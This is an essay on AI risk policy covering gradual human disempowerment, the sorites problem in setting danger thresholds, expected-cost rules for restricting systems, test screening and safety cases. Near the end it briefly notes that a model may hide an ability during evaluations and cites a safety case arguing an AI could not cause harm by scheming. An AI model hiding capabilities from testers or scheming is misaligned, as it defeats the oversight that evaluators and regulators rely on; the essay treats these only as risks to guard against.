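Past automation did not end human control. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because those machines replaced only narrow tasks. A calculator does the sums, but somebody still has to know which sums to do. AI may take over that judgement too, along with most of the new jobs people would otherwise move into.

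They add that wages could rise for years before falling. Suppose a job has ten steps that take equal time. When AI does five of them, a worker can produce twice as much and may be paid more. When AI does nine, the worker can produce ten times as much. When it does all ten, the employer no longer needs the worker. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that people will stay necessary.

This reply assumes that AI will eventually do nearly everything. If people remained better at one step in ten, or customers preferred a person for that step, the history of earlier machines would be a better guide.

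### Whether people would notice and stop

Suppose an accounting firm employs 20 accountants. In the first year, an AI system drafts tax returns and the accountants check every line. The system makes few mistakes, so by the third year they check only the returns it flags as unusual. The firm doesn't replace accountants who retire, and by the tenth year only two are left. They sign whatever the system produces because two people can't review 8,000 returns.

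Each of these decisions makes sense for the firm, since a rival that still paid 20 accountants would have to charge more. Students stop training as accountants because they expect the jobs to disappear, which makes the change hard to reverse. Throughout, the software has only prepared tax returns. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can drift in this way even if every AI system does what its user specified.

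One objection is that people will see what is happening and change course. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out opposition and conflict. There is already plenty of opposition. Legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and most of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an AI prescribing pilot.

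Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing the problem may not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also supports Jedlička. It suggests that people can correct such a problem, though late and after great harm, if they still have the power to do so.

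Nobody has measured which of these forces is stronger. Jedlička doesn't assume that opposition would be peaceful. In the paper, a "social singularity" is an abrupt social break that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, and it could happen before such AI exists.

### Whether ownership and votes are enough

People would still own companies and elect governments even if nobody needed their work, but historical examples show that owners can lose influence while keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin and adds that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples don't show that owners become poor, and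 the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to AI.

Votes might also matter less. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says, and the bodies overseeing those systems might themselves need AI to understand how they work. If the state supported everyone with taxes on AI companies, it would no longer depend on its citizens, who would rely on it for support. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it solves the economic problem by placing more trust in the state.

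Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. However, those governments still rely on younger people for taxes, soldiers and officials, so the example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need people for any of these.

Another objection is that the right kind of assistant would give people more power. A discussion on LessWrong, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, compares an AI system that acts as part of its user to prosthetic legs, and an independent agent to a sedan chair. One participant notes that Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would solve the problem. Such an assistant could make each accountant more capable, but it wouldn't give the firm a reason to keep 20 of them.

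### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to stay in control of AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so they expect the largest effects to take decades.

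They argue that people and organisations keep control of AI mainly through how they use it, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of people's jobs. They take accumulating harms such as inequality and concentrated power seriously, but think these are unlikely to be existential.

Narayanan's 2025 slides give some evidence of slow adoption. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. Use has grown since then, so the gap between trying AI and relying on it is more informative than the exact figures.

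Slow adoption gives people longer to notice and respond to gradual disempowerment, but doesn't refute the idea, since disempowerment could also take decades. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether the jobs controlling AI will last. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to firms that don't. Automation bias makes this more plausible, because reviewers who defer to the software catch few errors, and employers then have little reason to pay for the review. Laws and liability can give employers a reason to keep it, but governments can relax the laws, as Utah is doing in stages with its prescribing pilots.

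In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan clarified that his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence against the essay's claims. The response also stresses how much superintelligence could change, but this matters less for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require superintelligence or a discontinuity.

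In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but criticise people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. As evidence that AI still struggles with open-ended work, they cite a test in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

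Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask whether the trials could be faster too. Removing such bottlenecks could save lives. But a bottleneck is often a person whose work or consent an institution needs, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI removing that need. Kapoor and colleagues partly share this concern, since they call institutions a source of stability and want society's resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

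### How often people hand over whole tasks

Anthropic publishes data on how people divide work with its model Claude. For *Economic primitives* (2026), the company had Claude answer a fixed list of questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user contributes little beyond an instruction ("translate this document") or a round of corrections, and as augmentation if it is more collaborative.

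In that sample, 52% of conversations in the Claude chatbot were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The trade publication PPC Land reports that augmentation had risen to 53% by February 2026.

People therefore seem to hand over whole tasks almost as often as they collaborate, with little change over three months. But chatbot conversations don't show a shift to other products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares the chatbot and Cowork, the company's agent for office work, with Claude Code, its coding assistant. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chatbot or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code with the same underlying model.

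Suppose people automate 45% of their tasks in a chatbot and 80% in a coding assistant. If the coding assistant's share of all tasks grows from 10% to 50%, overall automation rises from 48.5% to 62.5%, even though people use each product in the same way as before.

The classification is also a poor measure of how much control people keep. Someone who asks for a translation may check every line of it, while someone who spends an hour discussing a job offer with Claude may simply do what it recommends. The transcripts come from only one company's customers, and they don't show what people do afterwards or whether they could manage without the software.

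Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 customers to their usage. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. They may in fact benefit most, but if delegation were slowly weakening people's position, its heaviest users might not be the first to object. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. The sample is also unrepresentative, with about 30% of respondents in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

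### Assessing reliance instead of products

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a regulator could examine every product correctly and still miss the danger. Banning the accounting firm's software would achieve little, because the firm could buy something similar. The same software is harmless in a firm that keeps 20 accountants who could prepare the returns themselves if it failed. The two firms differ in their reliance on the software, meaning how much work and judgement people have handed over and whether they could take it back.

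*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly concludes that, because no single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control, preventing it depends in large part on how societies adopt AI and make sure that people can still meet their needs.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They don't know at what values people would lose control, or how to tell helpful assistance from harmful replacement, so legislatures don't have a threshold they could adopt yet.

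They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each one means giving up some of AI's benefits, so companies and countries have a reason to avoid it.

Assessing reliance can't replace assessing individual systems. Judged by reliance alone, the drug-discovery generator would raise little concern, although one chemist can use it to look for poisons. The protein-structure predictor would also raise little concern, as long as biologists can still measure structures in the laboratory. Coding assistants would raise more, because a company that no longer employs anyone who understands its software can't easily stop using them.

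A single Dot that buys groceries is trivial by this standard. But if personal agents chose a third of what American consumers buy, they would direct spending equal to about 23% of the US economy, even if every customer approved every purchase.

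## Vague boundaries and the cost of error

Nobody knows how much reliance on AI is too much, and people dispute the thresholds proposed for individual systems. Such a line can be hard to draw because "dangerous" is vague and there is no fact about where it begins, or because there is a fact but nobody can measure it yet.

Suppose nobody knows whether a coding assistant could shut down a hospital's network. More testing may answer that question, but it can't settle whether 40 deaths would amount to a catastrophe, because the word "catastrophe" is vague. People have to choose a number, as California's legislators did when they settled on more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

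### A thousand small steps

Vague words lead to a puzzle called the sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

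Now imagine 1,001 models in a row. Model 0 can't break into any of 1,000 practice networks, model 1 can break into one, and so on up to model 1,000, which can break into them all. The same reasoning applies:

1. Model 0 isn't dangerous.
2. If a model isn't dangerous, the next one isn't either, because one more network makes no real difference.
3. Therefore model 1,000 isn't dangerous.

The argument also works in reverse. Model 1,000 is dangerous, and removing one network doesn't make a dangerous model safe, so model 0 is dangerous too. A company could defend every release with the original argument, and a campaigner could oppose every release with the reverse. Both conclusions are absurd, so the premise about small steps must be false, even though nobody can identify the step where it fails.

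Philosophers disagree about why it fails. On the epistemic theory, "dangerous" has a sharp boundary, so one model in the row is the last safe one, but people can't find out which. Most theorists think no fact settles which model is the last safe one. A regulator doesn't need to know who is right. Even a sharp boundary would depend on how people use the word "dangerous", so testing the models wouldn't reveal it.

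On either view, the clear cases stay clear. A man without a single hair is bald, although nobody can say how many hairs he would need to stop being bald. Our inability to say exactly where danger begins is therefore a bad argument against restricting a model that takes over hardened networks, or for restricting a protein-structure predictor.

Adding a "borderline" category doesn't remove the vagueness, because the line between clear and borderline cases is also blurred. But a law can still set a cutoff, just as countries set a voting age although nobody matures overnight. Choosing model 400 rather than model 410 as the cutoff may be arbitrary, but either is better than treating all 1,001 models alike.

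### Rules, standards and prison sentences

Legislators can draw the line with a precise rule or a broad standard. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to decide this before anyone acts. A standard leaves drivers to work it out for themselves and courts to do it again afterwards, so it takes more work to use.

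Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good rule about dangerous AI costs $20 million to write. A standard costs $2 million, but each developer spends an extra $100,000 per model on lawyers and testers. The rule becomes cheaper after 180 models, but it may be out of date by then, as California's threshold of 10^26 operations already seems to be. The British draft's ban on "material" improvements in certain skills is a standard, so it can still apply as techniques change, but developers have to guess how a court will apply it.

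The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts demand more precision from criminal laws because the consequences of guessing wrong are more severe and can include prison. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* adds that a 1982 Supreme Court decision allows economic regulation to be less precise.

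This difference makes sense for AI. A developer who misreads a reporting duty may file an unnecessary form, while one who misreads the American bill could face 20 years in prison. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that making developers register large models has little downside, but that restricting how they deploy models requires careful cost-benefit analysis.

A court can strike down a criminal law as too vague even if some cases clearly fall under it. In *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a clause that increased sentences for people previously convicted of conduct posing "a serious potential risk" of injury, although some crimes clearly fit that description. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence might face a similar challenge. In another case, a court found a ban on substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs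 too vague to apply to one substance because scientists disagreed about whether it was similar. AI evaluators could likewise disagree about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research.

Vagueness challenges rarely succeed, since courts don't reject a law just because some borderline cases are hard to decide. Legislators can also make a law less open to challenge by listing examples or requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind. For AI, they could specify tests and scores, though developers would then have a reason to game them.

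Legal uncertainty can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### When to restrict a system

Wherever the law puts the line, officials will sometimes restrict a safe system or allow a dangerous one. How sure they should be before they act depends on how bad each mistake is compared with the other.

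Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. Wrongly restricting a safe system costs B, the benefits people lose. Wrongly allowing a dangerous one costs H, the harm it does. Restriction is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. The expected cost of allowing the system is pH. Restriction is better when

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50%. If H is 99 times B, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so officials should restrict a system that is probably safe if its chance of being dangerous is above 1%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the equivalent rule in medicine for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. A doctor may give a mild drug on a weak suspicion of a deadly infection, but needs to be much surer before amputating a leg.

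People can agree on how likely a system is to be dangerous and still disagree about restricting it. Suppose two officials both think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. One judges the harm from allowing a dangerous model to be nine times the benefit of allowing a safe one, which gives a cutoff of 10%, and would allow the model. The other judges the harm to be 99 times the benefit, which gives a cutoff of 1%, and would restrict it. More testing will lead them to the same decision only if it moves the probability below 1% or above 10%.

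In an extreme example, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then lose an average of about 1,360 years if a safe superintelligence were never launched, and 40 if a deadly one were launched. Launching therefore increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97% (1,360/1,400).

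This result depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. If H also included a million years of future people's lives for each person alive today, and B stayed the same, the cutoff would fall to about 0.14%. Counting the benefits of superintelligence to future people would raise the cutoff again.

The cutoff also depends on the alternative to launching. Suppose a one-year pause would reveal whether the superintelligence was safe. If one person in 40 died during that year, people would lose an average of about 34 years of life each, instead of 1,360. The cutoff would then be 34/(34 + 40), or about 46%. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for delay, and in many of them the best strategy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, still calls Bostrom's support for acceleration "abhorrent"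 in present circumstances.

### Irreversible harm and guessed probabilities

One objection to the decision rule is that it compares only the immediate losses from the two mistakes. A regulator can lift a restriction later, but nobody can reverse deaths or recall published weights. Allowing a system can therefore remove the chance to act on what people learn later, and H should include the value of that chance.

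Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that society may be unable to give up once it has adopted it. They suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even if it became clear that the models harmed learning. In their model, society learns about the dangers over time, and the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly.

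Restricting AI can also do irreversible harm. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a ban delays a new medicine, lifting the ban later does not help the people who died waiting.

Another objection is that p is often a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government shouldn't impose costly policies based on numbers it can't justify. They cite a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. These estimates fall on opposite sides of a 1% cutoff.

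Forecasters' track records can't settle such a dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. It could take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better. An error that small hardly matters in predicting elections, but it could decide every case under a 1% cutoff.

A single probability also does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces nobody has seen. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls these proportions, 1/6 and 4/6, Belief and Plausibility, and recommends reporting both. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence or almost none, and further research is likely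 to be much more valuable in the second case.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise cutoff, but officials still have to decide whether to allow a system. If they allow it, they are acting as if p, the chance of danger, were below B/(B + H). The formula is therefore useful even without a reliable estimate of p. For example, a company that thinks a model's possible harm is 1,000 times its benefit can justify releasing it only if it believes the chance of danger is below about 0.1%, and others can ask for the evidence behind that belief.

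### Screening a thousand systems

When officials examine many systems, they can at least estimate how often their tests go wrong. Suppose 5 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. A quick test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, the results are:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| Cleared | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |

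Only about 8% of the flagged systems are dangerous, although the test is right about 95% of the time. Most alarms are false because real danger is so rare, as with the Soviet missile warnings. If 50 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, about half of the flagged systems would be dangerous.

An 8% chance of danger still justifies restriction if H is 99 times B. The loss would be 495B (5 × 99B) if all 1,000 systems were allowed and 995B if all were restricted. If only the flagged systems were restricted, the loss would be about 99B, made up of 49.75B from false alarms and 49.5B from missed danger.

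Suppose experts then examine each of the 54 flagged systems for a month, catching 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the safe ones, with errors independent of the quick test's. They will flag about 4.3 dangerous systems and one safe one, so about 81% of the systems still under restriction will be dangerous. They will also occasionally clear a dangerous system, raising the average number missed from 0.5 to about 0.7. The total cost still falls from 99B to about 73B, so the examinations are worth doing if each costs less than about half of B.

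The value of the examination also depends on H. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cutoffs for the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower cutoff, and should treat without testing above the higher one. The same logic applies to AI systems. Because of the suspicion raised by the quick test, a system that passes both of the examiners' checks still has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If H were 999 times B, the cutoff for restricting a system would be 0.1%, so officials should restrict this one whatever the examiners found, and the examination would be a waste of money.

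Real tests are unlikely to fail independently, because a model that hides an ability during the quick test may also hide it from the experts.

### Margins, graded duties and the burden of proof

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety below an uncertain line, like the buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest for improvements after release. Suppose experts agree that a model is dangerous if it scores 80 on a hacking test. If the test can be wrong by 5 points, and users could raise the score by another 10 after release, restrictions should start at 65.

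This margin protects people who might be harmed, but it disadvantages the developers and customers of harmless models that score between 65 and 80. Developers will also object that a model that scores 65 isn't much worse than one that scores 64. That is true, but raising the line one point at a time would eventually use up the margin.

When duties increase in steps, the exact position of each line matters less. A developer might have to register a model at one level, pay for outside testing at the next, and get a licence at a third. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a precedent from Britain's nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

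The decision rule supports this approach because each duty has its own costs and benefits. Suppose a model would do $1 billion of harm if it were dangerous. A ban would prevent all of that harm but sacrifice $100 million of benefits if the model were safe, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 9%. Registration that costs $10,000 and prevents only 1% of the harm is worthwhile above about 0.1%. Similarly, a much weaker suspicion can justify checking who uses a drug-discovery generator than would justify banning it.

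Graded duties let developers of borderline systems keep selling their products and give officials information. Small companies may struggle with the paperwork, and the government needs more skilled staff. The public loses if officials keep adding duties to a system they should have banned.

The law can also require the developer to show that a system is safe enough, rather than requiring officials to show that it is dangerous. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk stays below the regulator's maximum. The developer knows the system best, but also has the most to gain from a finding that it is safe enough.

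People exposed to the risk benefit, because a lack of evidence that a system is safe now keeps it off the market. Large companies may also benefit, since they can afford to prepare a long safety case and some smaller rivals can't. Customers lose out whenever a safe system is delayed or never released.

Customers can also bear some of the burden. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that applied a Google DeepMind safety case to a customer called RobotCorp. Google DeepMind had argued that its AI could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). But the argument relied partly on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model, so RobotCorp would have needed its own controls and safety case.

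*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI developers for often writing safety cases after building a system, to justify releasing it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

A safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's policy only 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what probability of that harm OpenAI would accept.
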